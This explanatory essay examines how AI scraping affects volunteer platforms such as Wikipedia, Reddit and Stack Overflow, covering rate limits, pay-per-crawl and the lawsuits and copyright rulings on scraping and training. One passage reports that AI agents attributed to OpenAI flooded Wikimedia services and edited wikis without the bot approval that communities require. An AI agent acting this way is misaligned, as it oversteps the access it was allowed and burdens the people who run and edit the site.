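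The limits also affect volunteers, who use automated tools to do much of Wikimedia's routine work. One volunteer, who had made more than 100,000 edits a month for three years, reported that two tools for describing pictures on Commons had effectively stopped working the day after the first limits took effect. Kinzler (2026), a Wikimedia engineer, replied that the Foundation did not want to break community tools but couldn't distinguish them from commercial scrapers, so toolmakers should have users log in or move the tools to Wikimedia's servers.

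Someone has to write the fix, usually an unpaid person with other things to do. The Foundation had earlier advised against logging in, because its servers could answer more logged-out requests from stored copies. One volunteer developer complained that adding the preferred login method to a home-made bot takes considerable work, and that winning a community's approval for a bot can take a month of discussion. OpenRefine (2026), the project behind an open-source program for cleaning up data, had to draw up a plan in April to deal with Wikimedia's rate limiting, and resolved the problem that month.

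The Foundation replied that contributors do not have to pay, since high-volume community bots can ask for an exemption and people working for Wikimedia's mission can request free Enterprise access. Enterprise also raised its free allowance for one API from 5,000 to 50,000 requests a month, as Wikimedia's *Tech News 2026* (2026) announced in June. These measures address the complaint about money better than the one about time, because contributors now spend some of their volunteer hours restoring access that worked the month before.

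By 4 May the second phase was in place and the Foundation had switched from hourly to per-minute limits, which spread requests more evenly. According to Wikipedia's *Tech news* (2026), the Foundation had identified around 64% of automated API traffic, and some operators were changing their behaviour. The 64% is the share of automated traffic the Foundation can attribute to someone, not the share it slows or refuses. It isn't comparable with the earlier 33%, which was a share of all API requests.

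Datta (2026), in *Demystifying the 2026–27 Annual Plan*, says the Foundation hopes its engineers will spend 50% less time fighting scrapers, more commercial bots will move to Enterprise, and there will be spare capacity to serve popular media to human readers. If the limits free engineers to improve the editing software, they will help contributors, though they won't bring back lost readers.

### Crawlers that look like people

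Rate limits depend on telling visitors apart, and some scrapers' operators try to prevent that. MediaWiki describes scrapers that route requests through home internet connections to pass as readers, so countermeasures can affect real readers too. According to heise online's *Wikipedia*, the bots that the Foundation at first counted as readers in 2025 behaved in ways designed to evade its detection.

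Rate limits on each IP address fail against an operator with enough addresses. Open Future's *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop* (2026) cites an engineer at OpenStreetMap, the volunteer-made world map, who saw coordinated scraping from 100,000 addresses in one week. If each address made 500 requests an hour, they could together fetch, in under ten minutes, as many pages as English Wikipedia has articles.

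Small organisations have fewer ways to defend themselves. Open Future reports repeated outages at the open-source software projects KDE, GNOME and Fedora, and a 2025 survey in which 27 of 43 heritage institutions attributed recent surges in traffic to AI training bots. Some sites now make each visitor's browser solve a small calculation before they send a page. Readers barely notice the delay, but a scraper requesting millions of pages from many addresses has to use substantial computing power. The test also blocks visitors with old browsers or with scripts switched off, and archiving software that can't do the calculation.

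Rules written for single-purpose crawlers fit AI agents badly. These programs carry out multi-step tasks on their own, and one may fetch pages, run searches and edit at the same time. *Wikimedia links OpenAI agents to an outage and unauthorized activity* (Holt, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Wikimedia linked OpenAI's agents to an outage and said it was "deeply concerned". According to InternetUA's *Wikimedia звинуватила AI-агентів OpenAI у мільйонах запитів до своїх платформ* (2026), agents that the Wikimedia Foundation attributes to OpenAI made millions of API requests, crawled millions of pages and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the search service for Wikidata, Wikimedia's database of facts. The Foundation thinks this may have contributed to a partial failure of that service in May. The agents also edited wikis without the approval that communities require for bots, though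 mostly on test pages.

### Login walls and closed archives

A forum can require every visitor to log in, which would stop most simple crawlers but also hide the forum from search engines and casual readers. Petrillo and Müller reject a login requirement for Wikipedia because it would contradict the site's mission of giving the world access to knowledge. The objection for Stack Overflow is more practical, since it recruits its contributors from casual readers.

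Platforms have preferred to close off bulk access to their content and leave the pages open, as Stack Exchange did with its data dump and Reddit is doing with its public API. Readers notice neither change, but contributors can lose a safeguard, because a public dump lets them restart the site elsewhere with the whole archive if the owner ruins it.

Closing a data dump does little to stop an AI firm that is willing to scrape the pages, and Wikimedia's experience suggests that offering one does little to prevent scraping either. According to the notes in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Responsible Use of Infrastructure*, staff told volunteers in 2025 that a dump of Commons' images would not help, because free dumps of Wikipedia's text had not stopped the bots. The notes also record the view that incentives would not work without penalties.

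Dumps matter a great deal to small users who follow the rules, though they make little difference to the large scrapers. Wikimedia Finland, a volunteer association, had once downloaded all of Commons to make some calculations. Because no dump existed, it faced another three-month project to fetch a petabyte (a million gigabytes).

### Charging for each page

Cloudflare, whose servers stand between visitors and roughly a fifth of all websites, began testing "pay per crawl" in July 2025. It uses the status code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's designers reserved in the 1990s and hardly anyone had used.

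1. The site's owner decides whether to admit, block or charge each crawler, and sets one price per request for the whole site.
2. The AI firm registers its crawler with Cloudflare and publishes a cryptographic key. The crawler signs its requests with a matching secret key, so an impostor can't borrow its name.
3. The crawler requests a page. Cloudflare withholds it and returns code 402 with the price.
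4. If the price is acceptable, the crawler repeats the request with a line agreeing to pay it. A crawler can also state the most it will pay in its first request, which saves a round trip.
5. Cloudflare sends the page with a confirmation of the charge. It later bills the AI firm and pays the site.

A crawler without an account at Cloudflare can't pay, so for that crawler a price amounts to a block.

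The scheme appeals to forums because they can charge without negotiating a contract, which a hobbyist site with a few thousand members could never do. Stack Overflow's chief executive endorsed the scheme at its launch and argued that platforms could reinvest the money in their communities. A forum's income depends on how often AI firms need to fetch its pages again. If a forum charged half a cent for each of two million pages, a complete copy would cost $10,000, and the buyer could train any number of models on it. Retrieval could bring in more, because an AI product may fetch the same page whenever users ask about the page's subject, unless the firm stores a copy.

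The scheme also works only if the buyer can't get the text more cheaply elsewhere. Much of Stack Overflow's archive is already in public collections, so the forum can charge mainly for new posts, which are becoming scarce. A disguised crawler pays nothing unless Cloudflare detects it. The payment goes to the platform, which may or may not use it in ways that contributors would notice.

Sites that use the scheme rely on Cloudflare, which has a conflict of interest because it sells both crawler blocking and a crawler. It released the crawler in March 2026. A publisher, Thomas Baekdal, found that blocking it did not work as expected and accused Cloudflare of betraying publishers, according to wpfolio's *cloudflare built the scraper it promised to block*. The newsletter reports that a Cloudflare product director apologised and that the block worked when Baekdal tried again on 16 March. The conflict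 of interest remains. Site owners also had to state their preferences in six different places in Cloudflare's products.

### When refusing AI means refusing search

A forum can block GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, and still appear in ChatGPT's search results, because OpenAI uses a separate crawler for search. Since 2023, sites have also been able to keep their text out of training for Google's Gemini models by naming "Google-Extended" in robots.txt. But the AI Overviews that Google launched in 2024 drew on pages collected by Googlebot, which also feeds ordinary search, so a site that blocked Googlebot to stay out of the summaries would also have disappeared from Google's results. In January 2026 the UK's competition regulator proposed requiring Google to let publishers opt out of the AI features while staying in ordinary search.

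Few forums can do without search engines, because strangers with questions find them that way. In mid-2024 Reddit changed its robots.txt to refuse crawlers generally, and its recent posts soon vanished from Bing and several smaller search engines. Reddit said some search companies would not make enforceable promises about AI use. Google, which already had a licence, kept its access. Reddit could give up the other search engines because Google sent it most of its search visitors. A small forum has no comparable deal and would lose readers if it refused search crawlers.

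Blocking only AI crawlers may also reduce visits by people. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production*, compared news publishers that blocked AI bots in robots.txt with publishers that did not. Among large publishers, blocking reduced visits by people by 14%. Total traffic fell by 23%, but that figure includes the bots. Blocked sites may appear less often in AI answers and so get fewer clicks from them, though publishers that chose to block may also have differed from the others in ways the comparison missed.

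People rarely visit newspaper sites to write, so the result may not apply exactly to forums. It still gives forums that block training crawlers a reason to allow retrieval crawlers, whose links can bring readers.

### Archives, researchers and hobbyists

Noble's main argument against restricting crawlers is that it also hurts users other than AI firms. Journalists and watchdog groups collect public pages automatically to investigate discrimination, security researchers use the same methods to find flaws, and the Internet Archive saves old versions of websites. These users have small budgets and no legal department. A blocked AI firm can buy a licence, hire engineers or find another copy of the data, while a doctoral student who is blocked usually changes the research question.

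Reddit's API pricing is the best-known example. From July 2023 Reddit charged heavy commercial users $0.24 for every 1,000 API requests, after Huffman had argued that it should not give valuable data to the world's largest companies for free. Apollo, a popular app for reading Reddit, was making about seven billion requests a month. Its developer, Christian Selig, calculated that it would owe around $20 million a year and shut it down. Thousands of communities went private in protest that June, many of them run by moderators who relied on outside apps. Reddit also cut off Pushshift, an archive of its posts that had supplied data for hundreds of academic papers, and later restored its access only for moderators' use.

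Reddit replied that more than 90% of apps fell within a free allowance and that it would exempt non-commercial accessibility apps and moderator tools. Participation has held up better than the protesters expected. Reddit had about 73 million daily users at the end of 2023 and 116 million in the third quarter of 2025. Much of that growth came from Google, which showed Reddit more prominently over the same period, so it isn't proof that the pricing was harmless. It does show that a forum can offend many of its most active volunteers and keep growing, at least while search sends new people to replace them, as it does not for Stack Overflow.

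User counts don't reflect what researchers lose when access is restricted. A study of how rumours spread on Reddit doesn't add to Reddit's revenue, and if it is never written, the people it might have helped won't know what they missed.

In August 2025 Reddit restricted the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores dated copies of web pages, to little more than Reddit's home page. Reddit said that AI companies had been taking its content from the Archive's copies, and that the Archive kept posts which users had since deleted. Blocking GPTBot does little for a site if an AI firm can collect the same pages from another server, and people who delete embarrassing posts have a fair interest in seeing them disappear. But the block covers every thread, including those nobody wants deleted, and outsiders can no longer check what a Reddit discussion contained on a given day.

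Measures against AI crawlers can also harm online communities that copied nothing for AI models, such as Wikipedia. Its editors have to cite published sources, and they rely on archived copies when a link dies. Open Future warns that as sites close themselves with robots.txt, paywalls and bot-blocking, Wikipedians have fewer pages they can refer to. This can make encyclopedia entries harder to check.

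Wikimedia's exemptions are more careful than Reddit's prices because the Foundation considers a client's purpose as well as how much it takes. Critics still see a danger in any paid tier. *Mining the commons* describes the Foundation's access deals with large technology companies as sensible cost recovery that also comes "uncomfortably close to enclosure", the fencing-off of land that people once shared. The comparison is weak while anyone can still read every page and download the text for free, but it would fit if the free channels became slower each year as the paid one improved.

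Exemptions also require clients to prove who they are. Creative Commons supports better ways of identifying bots if they protect privacy and public-interest uses. Someone also has to decide who qualifies. In a discussion on Wikimedia Phabricator, developers considered giving higher limits to editors who already hold trusted roles, since their communities have vetted them, but a newcomer trying out a first script has no such record.

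## Suing scrapers for breach of contract and circumvention

A platform can sue the operator of a scraper that gets past its defences, but usually not for copying, because the platform holds only a non-exclusive licence to its users' posts. Reddit, for example, owns only the posts and comments it wrote itself. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), a law firm's summary of one of Reddit's suits, reports that these number in the tens of thousands, on a site that hosts billions.

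Platforms therefore sue over how the scraper obtained the posts. They can claim under state law that the scraper broke the site's terms of use or interfered with its servers, and under federal law that it bypassed a technical barrier. The federal anti-hacking statute has been of little use since 2022, when an appeals court ruled in a case between LinkedIn and the data company hiQ that scraping public pages probably doesn't violate it. LinkedIn won later that year by relying on its user agreement, which prohibited scraping.

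### Reddit's five claims against Anthropic

Reddit sued Anthropic in San Francisco Superior Court on 4 June 2025, accusing it of scraping posts to train Claude. Reddit made five claims, all under California law.

| Claim | What Reddit alleges |
|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Anthropic used the site under a user agreement that forbids commercial scraping |
| Unjust enrichment | Anthropic profited from access it got by evading safeguards and misstating its compliance |
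| Trespass to chattels (interfering with someone's property) | Anthropic's bots burdened Reddit's servers |
| Tortious interference with contract | Anthropic knowingly disrupted the privacy promises Reddit makes to its users |
| Unfair competition | Anthropic's conduct broke California's law on business practices |

Anthropic moved the case to federal court a month later, arguing that Reddit's claims were really about copying, which federal copyright law governs. Fair use is a defence to copyright infringement but not to breach of contract. If copyright law displaced ("preempted") Reddit's state claims, Reddit would have few grounds left to sue, since it doesn't own its users' posts.

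Section 301 of the US Copyright Act preempts a state-law claim if the work is of a kind that copyright covers and the right asserted is equivalent to one of a copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as the right to copy or distribute. A claim is not preempted if it requires an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from infringement. A complaint that Anthropic scraped a site after agreeing not to arguably has such an element because it depends on a promise, while a complaint that Anthropic copied posts without permission does not.

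*Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Judge Trina Thompson thought Reddit's content probably met the first condition but found that none of the claims met the second. She wrote that the claims concerned limits on how and why visitors may access the site, harm to its servers, promises to users and Anthropic's alleged misrepresentations. Her reasoning on interference with contract was the furthest removed from copyright. *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) explains that she held this claim protects users' privacy, which has nothing to do with the right to reproduce a work.

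Her order, entered on 30 March 2026, returned the case to state court and decided only where it will be heard. The order says the two companies are "contractually bound" by Reddit's user agreement, but the judge was working from Reddit's allegations, and federal courts must resolve any doubt in favour of sending a case back. Anthropic's lawyer agreed at the hearing that the user agreement allows bots but forbids scraping, yet called the contract itself only "an allegation of a bargain".

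The case is now in San Francisco Superior Court (No. CGC-25-625892). By late September 2026, Anthropic had not yet had to answer the allegations on the merits. It can still dispute that it accepted Reddit's terms, and can probably argue preemption again as a defence.

### When terms of use act like copyright

Two years earlier, in May 2024, Judge William Alsup of the same federal district dismissed similar claims in *X Corp. v. Bright Data*. X, the social network formerly called Twitter, had sued Bright Data, a company that scrapes public web pages and sells the data, for breach of contract, trespass and other state-law wrongs.

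X's users, like Reddit's, keep their copyright and give the platform a non-exclusive licence. Alsup reasoned that if X could use its terms to forbid anyone from copying and selling those posts, it would create a private copyright system that conflicted with the one Congress enacted. X could then block copying that the posts' owners welcome or that fair use allows. He also objected that X wanted both the legal protection available to sites that host other people's material and an owner's power to exclude others from using it. The trespass claim failed because X had not plausibly alleged that the scraping impaired its servers.

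The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. Alsup asked whether X's claims obstructed the purposes of copyright law as a whole, which is a broader test than Thompson's section 301 comparison. He was also deciding whether X had a case, while she was deciding only whether Reddit's case could stay in federal court. Neither ruling binds the state judge who now has the Reddit case.

Reddit can answer Alsup's objection better on its claims about deleted posts and false statements than on its claim that Anthropic broke a ban on commercial scraping. The claims about deleted posts and false statements would make sense even if nobody held copyright. The scraping claim is much closer to what X argued, because the ban lets Reddit decide who may copy its users' writing and charge for it.

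This kind of contract claim failed for Genius, another site built by volunteers. Genius publishes song lyrics that its users transcribe, but it doesn't own the songs. It accused Google of breaching its terms of service by displaying the transcriptions. In 2022, a federal appeals court in New York held that copyright law preempted the claim, because a promise not to copy the lyrics added nothing to what copyright already covers. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

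Contract claims also depend on the wording of the terms. In January 2024 a California court found that Meta's terms for Facebook and Instagram did not prohibit Bright Data from scraping public pages while logged out. A platform can rewrite its terms after such a ruling, but it is harder to show that a company agreed to them when its crawler never created an account or clicked a button.

### The ban on breaking digital locks

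Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress passed in 1998 with pirated DVDs and software in mind, applies whether or not the scraper agreed to anything. It prohibits circumventing a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work, and separately prohibits making or offering tools for that purpose. A measure qualifies if a visitor ordinarily has to supply information or go through a process, "with the authority of the copyright owner", to reach the work.

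The DMCA appeals to platforms because it lets "any person injured" by a violation sue, and judges have read this to include companies that don't own the works. It also allows damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act. SerpApi, a Texas company with about 42 staff, sells automated access to Google's search results. It calculated that the minimum damages in Google's suit against it would be $7.06 trillion, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026). A court is unlikely to award that much, but the prospect of paying even a small part of it could push a scraper to settle.

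In December 2025, in the publisher Ziff Davis's suit against OpenAI, Judge Sidney Stein ruled that a crawler does not circumvent an access control by ignoring robots.txt, which asks crawlers to stay out but does not block them. Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* (2025) describes this as the first such ruling in AI copyright litigation. A forum that relies on robots.txt alone therefore has little chance of winning a claim under section 1201.

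Google's SearchGuard, launched in January 2025, blocks most automated systems. It sends unfamiliar visitors a small program that their browser must run, which an ordinary browser does without the user noticing. It can also show a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from bots. Google alleges that SerpApi disguises its queries as human ones, solves a challenge once, and then shares the resulting pass with other machines so they can skip the challenge.

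Reddit became involved because Google's search results display parts of its users' posts. In an October 2025 complaint, Reddit (2025) alleged that SerpApi and two other companies, Oxylabs and AWMProxy, opened almost three billion results pages containing Reddit material in two weeks that July. It also sued the AI search company Perplexity as a buyer of the data. Reddit says it planted a test post that only Google's crawler could reach, and that Perplexity's answers contained the text within hours.

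### Two courts and one lock

Reddit sued the scraper SerpApi in New York in October 2025, and Google sued it in California that December. Both cases involved the same SearchGuard system, and the two federal judges agreed on some points but reached opposite results. In California, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Google's suit on 20 July 2026, with permission to refile part of it. In New York, Judge Paul Engelmayer let most of Reddit's suit proceed on 31 July.

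| Question | Google's suit (California) | Reddit's suit (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Can a company that doesn't own the works sue? | Yes | Yes |
| Did Google or Reddit adequately allege circumvention? | Yes | Yes |
| Does SearchGuard protect copyrighted works? | Not on results pages that contain none | Plausibly, since some excerpts of posts are creative enough |
| Did the copyright owners authorise it? | Google did not show that they did | Plausibly, through Reddit's agreements with its users and Google |

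Google described its search results as publicly available information arranged by relevance, often accompanied by a Knowledge Panel, a box that "may contain some copyrighted content". According to PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026), Gonzalez Rogers took this as an admission that some results pages contain nothing copyrighted. She permanently dismissed the claims over those pages because the DMCA protects access controls only when they guard copyrighted work.

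Pages with copyrighted material raised a different problem because other people own that material. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Gonzalez Rogers dismisses Google's DMCA anti-circumvention claim v. SerpApi* (2026) quotes the judge's finding that Google had alleged nothing to suggest that SearchGuard controlled access to the material "with the authority of the copyright owner[s]". Google had licences to display the material, but a licence to display a picture doesn't necessarily include permission to restrict access to it. The judge let Google try again on this point.

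Reddit's complaint was more specific, describing terms in its agreement with Google that restricted how Google could use the posts and required them to be protected from unauthorised access. Engelmayer wrote that the California decision was "not to the contrary", because Reddit had gone "beyond the bare allegation" that Google held licences, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Pixel Envy's *SerpApi's Motion to Dismiss Reddit Lawsuit Fails*. He also held that copyright owners need only authorise access controls in general, because companies could hardly revise their contracts every time they introduced a new security system.

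The judge rejected SerpApi's argument that a measure can't control access to pages that any person can read. He compared SearchGuard to a door that uses facial recognition to admit residents and turn others away. He held that Reddit could sue Perplexity as well as SerpApi, because Perplexity allegedly ran the queries itself. A buyer of scraped data, such as an AI firm that gets forum posts through an intermediary, may therefore be liable for circumvention if it operates the scraping tool.

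Engelmayer dismissed one of Reddit's DMCA claims, about tools that defeat limits on copying, because SearchGuard controls who gets in but not what they do afterwards. He also dismissed the unfair competition and unjust enrichment claims as preempted, finding that in the New York case they were essentially about unauthorised copying. Thompson had let the same kinds of claim proceed against Anthropic. Reddit's conspiracy claim survived because it depends on an agreement to circumvent SearchGuard.

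Google then tried to use Reddit's arguments in the version of its complaint it filed on 10 August. It cited its agreement with Reddit as one of four sources of permission for SearchGuard and alleged that Reddit had "specifically asked Google to employ technical measures" against scrapers, according to PPC Land's *SerpApi faces revived Google scraping claims built on Reddit licensing terms*. SerpApi replied that Google had never shown the court the agreement and was only quoting Reddit's description of it from the New York case.

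On 9 November Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the suit again and rejected all four sources, including the Reddit agreement. Google's vague pleading the first time therefore no longer fully explains why the two courts differ. The agreement plausibly supplied permission in New York but, as Google described it, did not do so in California. The rulings come from different federal circuits, so neither judge has to follow the other, and an appeals court may have to decide.

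Neither ruling settles whether the scraping was legal. Schwartz (2026) notes in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* that the California court has not held SerpApi's practices lawful. The court gave Google until 30 November to file a third version of its complaint or lose the case for good. Reddit still has to prove what Engelmayer found only plausible. He also left open whether section 1201 applies when the copying after a circumvention infringes no copyright, a question on which appeals courts disagree. If it doesn't, a scraper could escape liability by showing that its copying was fair use.

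### Control over posts the platform does not own

Mike Masnick, who founded the technology blog Techdirt, objects that these suits give platforms control over writing that belongs to other people. Masnick (2026), in *Judge Rejects Google's Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*, points out that Reddit's users hold the copyright in their posts, that SerpApi scraped Google, not Reddit, and that none of the companies Reddit sued had signed Reddit's agreement with Google. He sees the cases as attempts to put a "toll booth" on the open web. He argues that they are aimed mainly at AI companies but shut out everyone else too.

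His point about ownership is also a serious legal argument. In its August motion, SerpApi (2026) argued that Google had identified no agreement in which Reddit's users let Reddit put access controls on their posts or let others do so. Engelmayer thought the broad licence in Reddit's user agreement could be enough. He may be right about the contract, but the licence is weak evidence of what contributors want. Someone who answered a question about tax forms in 2015 accepted the agreement in order to post the answer, years before SearchGuard existed. Some contributors would gladly keep AI firms out, while others want as many people as possible to find what they wrote.

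His worry about everyone else also has some support. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had scraped posts for its reports on hate speech, for breach of contract. A federal judge dismissed the suit in March 2024 after concluding that X was trying to punish the nonprofit for its criticism, but a smaller research group might have given up before a ruling. Section 1201 could be harder on researchers than contract law because it lets a court award damages without proof of actual loss.

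Google is an awkward defender of other people's content, since it built its search engine by copying websites. Its general counsel, DeLaine Prado (2025), defended the suit in *Why we're taking legal action against SerpApi's unlawful scraping* by arguing that SerpApi overrides the choices of websites and rightsholders about who should have access. Yet to prove that SearchGuard protects copyrighted work, Google has to emphasise how much of its results pages belongs to others. Meredith Rose of Public Knowledge, a nonprofit that works on copyright and internet policy, told Ars Technica that Google had talked itself "into a little bit of a corner".

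Reddit's best reply concerns deleted posts, which a scraper may keep showing in answers if it ignores Reddit's deletion notices. Engelmayer accepted that bypassing the deletion feature could harm Reddit's reputation, because the feature helps people speak candidly about subjects such as mental health and fertility. This is the only part of the platforms' case that bears directly on participation, since people may write less if they can't delete what they wrote. So far, Reddit has only had to allege that effect, not prove it.

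The privacy argument doesn't justify everything Reddit asks for. A rule that scrapers must remove deleted posts would protect the users who deleted them without stopping anyone from copying other posts, and it would also apply to firms that pay for a licence. When Reddit seeks compensation for licences it failed to sell, it is pursuing a commercial interest unrelated to users' privacy.

The argument about server costs is weaker for Reddit than for some other forums. SerpApi's queries burden Google's computers, so Reddit can't claim that cost in New York. It can claim server costs against Anthropic, but the roughly 100,000 bot visits it alleges would be only about 0.1% of one day's traffic, even if each of Reddit's more than 100 million daily users loaded just one page. California's supreme court held in 2003 that unwanted electronic messages count as trespass only if they damage a computer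 system or impair how it works, and Reddit may struggle to show that on this number alone.

### Who gains if a platform wins

Reddit asks the New York court for damages and an order against further scraping and use of its data, according to Bloomberg Government's *Reddit Sues Perplexity, Others Over Alleged Data Scraping*. Reddit argues that it lost profits because SerpApi's tool removed Perplexity's reason to buy a licence as other AI firms had done, a theory Engelmayer found plausible. The licence would have covered posts written by Reddit's users, but any damages would go to Reddit. Those users are not parties to the suit, and nothing obliges Reddit to share the money with them or spend it on moderation tools. A contributor who wanted compensation would have to sue separately for infringement of her own copyright.

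An order to stop would change Perplexity's answers more directly. Without Reddit's posts, Perplexity might give worse advice on matters such as choosing headphones, and some people might visit Reddit instead. But Perplexity could buy a licence and continue as before, which seems to be the result Reddit wants. The order would then raise the price of the posts without bringing anyone back to the forum. It could also reduce visits to Reddit if Perplexity stopped linking to its discussions.

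These claims are least useful to the forums that have lost the most contributors. Stack Overflow and Wikipedia publish under CC BY-SA, which already permits commercial copying by anyone who follows its terms, so a contract that forbids such copying is hard to reconcile with the licence. Circumvention claims are also difficult because, under version 4.0 of the licence, authors agree not to assert any right to stop people from bypassing technical locks to use the work as the licence allows. A platform would find it hard to argue that those authors had authorised the lock, unless it could rely on separate rights, as Stack Overflow might.

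The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, would do better to sue over harm to its servers. Judges have been most willing to let state-law claims proceed when they concern something other than copying, and the foundation has measured how much of its most expensive traffic comes from bots. If it could show that a particular firm's crawlers slowed the site or caused an outage, it could seek compensation for the damage while leaving everyone free to reuse the text.

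## Copyright and privacy law as limits on training

A contributor holds the copyright in her answer from the moment she writes it, so she can object to the copying itself, which a platform usually can't do. An AI firm that copies the answer into a training dataset infringes her copyright unless she has given permission or an exception covers the copying. Most disputes over training concern whether an exception applies. US courts decide case by case whether a use is fair, while the European Union allows data mining unless the rightholder has objected. Privacy law gives contributors a separate claim, because posts contain information about the people who write them.

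### Fair use and the first rulings on training

US judges decide whether a use is fair by weighing four factors, with no set formula: the purpose of the use, the nature of the copied work, how much of the work was taken, and the effect on its market. For the first factor, they mainly ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it does something new instead of substituting for the original.

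In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by three authors, Judge Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training Claude on books was "quintessentially transformative" and a fair use. He compared it to teaching schoolchildren to write, which also produces competing authors. The plaintiffs had not alleged that Claude's answers copied their books, and Alsup noted that the case would be different if they had.

Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by 13 authors, but he thought that training without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances. Unlike a schoolchild, a model can produce enough competing books to lower demand for the originals, a harm he called market dilution. The authors lost because they offered almost no evidence of it. Chhabria also refused to count the fees they might have earned by licensing their books for training. Counting them would be circular,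 because AI firms would owe such fees only if the law required permission. Alsup rejected the same claim.

Morrison Foerster (2026), a law firm that has defended OpenAI, sees a consensus forming that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative, with sharp disagreement on other issues. The first appeals court to consider AI training, the federal Third Circuit in Philadelphia, ruled against the AI firm, though on unusual facts. ROSS Intelligence built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court opinions. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos to train it, basing many of the memos' questions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors write for Thomson Reuters' research service, Westlaw. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), the court held on 29 September that the use was not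 fair because ROSS "aspired to be a direct competitor" and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose.

ROSS's product only returned existing text. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the court stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, though lawyers expect other litigants to test the reasoning almost immediately. In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, Madigan (2026) makes the rightholders' case for reading the decision broadly.

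The next ruling may come in a suit over song lyrics. Music publishers want Judge Eumi Lee to hold that Anthropic infringed the lyrics of 499 songs both in training and in Claude's answers, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). Anthropic replies that the training was fair use and that users cause any copied output. At a hearing on 21 October 2026, Lee seemed open to the fair use defence and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might qualify. Nine days later she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about which kinds of output were at issue, as Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports. Lyrics are short, like forum posts, so her treatment of near-copies could matter to forum contributors.

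### Fair use and a forum answer

The ROSS decision helps contributors argue that copyright protects short, practical texts. Thomson Reuters tells its editors to keep headnotes within 800 characters where possible and generally to follow the court's own language, yet the judges found the headnotes original enough for copyright. A Stack Overflow answer that explains a bug in the author's own words should pass the same test. A standard line of code may not be protected, because under the merger rule copyright does not cover wording when there are very few ways to express the idea. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the judges got this rule wrong, which would mean they protected too much.

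The finding about similar purpose also fits forums better than novels, because a chatbot that explains a Python error does nearly the same job as a Stack Overflow page on the same error. But Thomson Reuters both owned the headnotes and stood to lose customers. On a forum, the programmer owns the answer she wrote, but it is the platform that loses visitors. She can't easily prove market harm because she gave the answer away for free.

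She could argue that AI firms now pay for forum posts, as Google pays Reddit, and that free copying undermines those sales. Alsup and Chhabria would not have counted that loss, but the US Copyright Office reasoned in its May 2025 report on training that lost licence fees can weigh against fair use if a licensing market exists or is likely to develop. Even then, buyers want millions of posts at once and buy them from the platform rather than from individual posters.

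### What the $1.5 billion settlement paid for

Alsup's ruling on how Anthropic obtained its books cost the company far more than any ruling on training. Anthropic had bought and scanned some books, which he ruled was fair use, but it had also downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate libraries to keep in a permanent collection. He held that the pirated collection was not fair use, regardless of how Anthropic later used it, and the company settled before trial.

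Chhabria connected downloading and training more closely, treating Meta's downloads as part of its purpose of training a model. He left open whether Meta had also distributed pirated books while downloading them, and that claim was still pending in the latest status report by the law firm McKool Smith. If other courts follow Alsup, AI firms can be liable for obtaining data unlawfully even if training on it is lawful.

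Araceli Martínez-Olguín, a federal judge in California, approved Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement on 20 July 2026. Her *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 for each of 482,460 works, four times the usual minimum award of $750. Rightholders had claimed 91.3% of the works by April. They gave up only claims over past copying, and can still sue over Claude's outputs or anything Anthropic did on or after 25 August 2025.

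Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files. It has stated that neither pirate library was in the training data of any model it released commercially, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). The settlement is therefore a poor guide to the damages courts would award for training.

To qualify for the Anthropic settlement, a book needed a US copyright registration dated within five years of publication. The registration also had to predate Anthropic's download or come within three months of publication. About 7% of the roughly seven million works in the pirated collections qualified. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) explains that the vast majority were excluded because they were foreign or unregistered.

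| Condition for payment | A typical Reddit comment |
|---|---|
| It appears on a list of books from two pirate libraries | No, since anyone could read it on the open web |
| It has an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent number | No |
| Its owner registered it in time | Almost never |
| The administrator can find the owner | Only if someone can connect the username to a person |

Registration matters outside the settlement too. An American author has to register a work, or have the Copyright Office refuse it, before she can sue. If she registers only after the infringement began, and more than three months after publication, she can't claim the fixed awards of $750 to $150,000 per work or recover her legal fees. She would have to prove what she lost or what the infringer gained from her particular work. For a free answer about a printer driver, both sums would be close to nothing, so no lawyer would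 take the case for a share of the award.

The Copyright Office offers a cheaper way to register short online texts. For $65, or $1.30 each for a full batch, an author can register up to 50 posts published within the same three-month period, and she can use a pseudonym. Each post must have between 50 and 17,500 words, so shorter comments don't qualify. Late registration doesn't restore the fixed awards for copying that had already begun.

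The settlement's price would not work for forums even if posts qualified. At $3,000 each, a billion Reddit posts would cost $3 trillion. Spreading Anthropic's $1.5 billion over the same posts would come to $1.50 each, probably less than the cost of finding a post's author.

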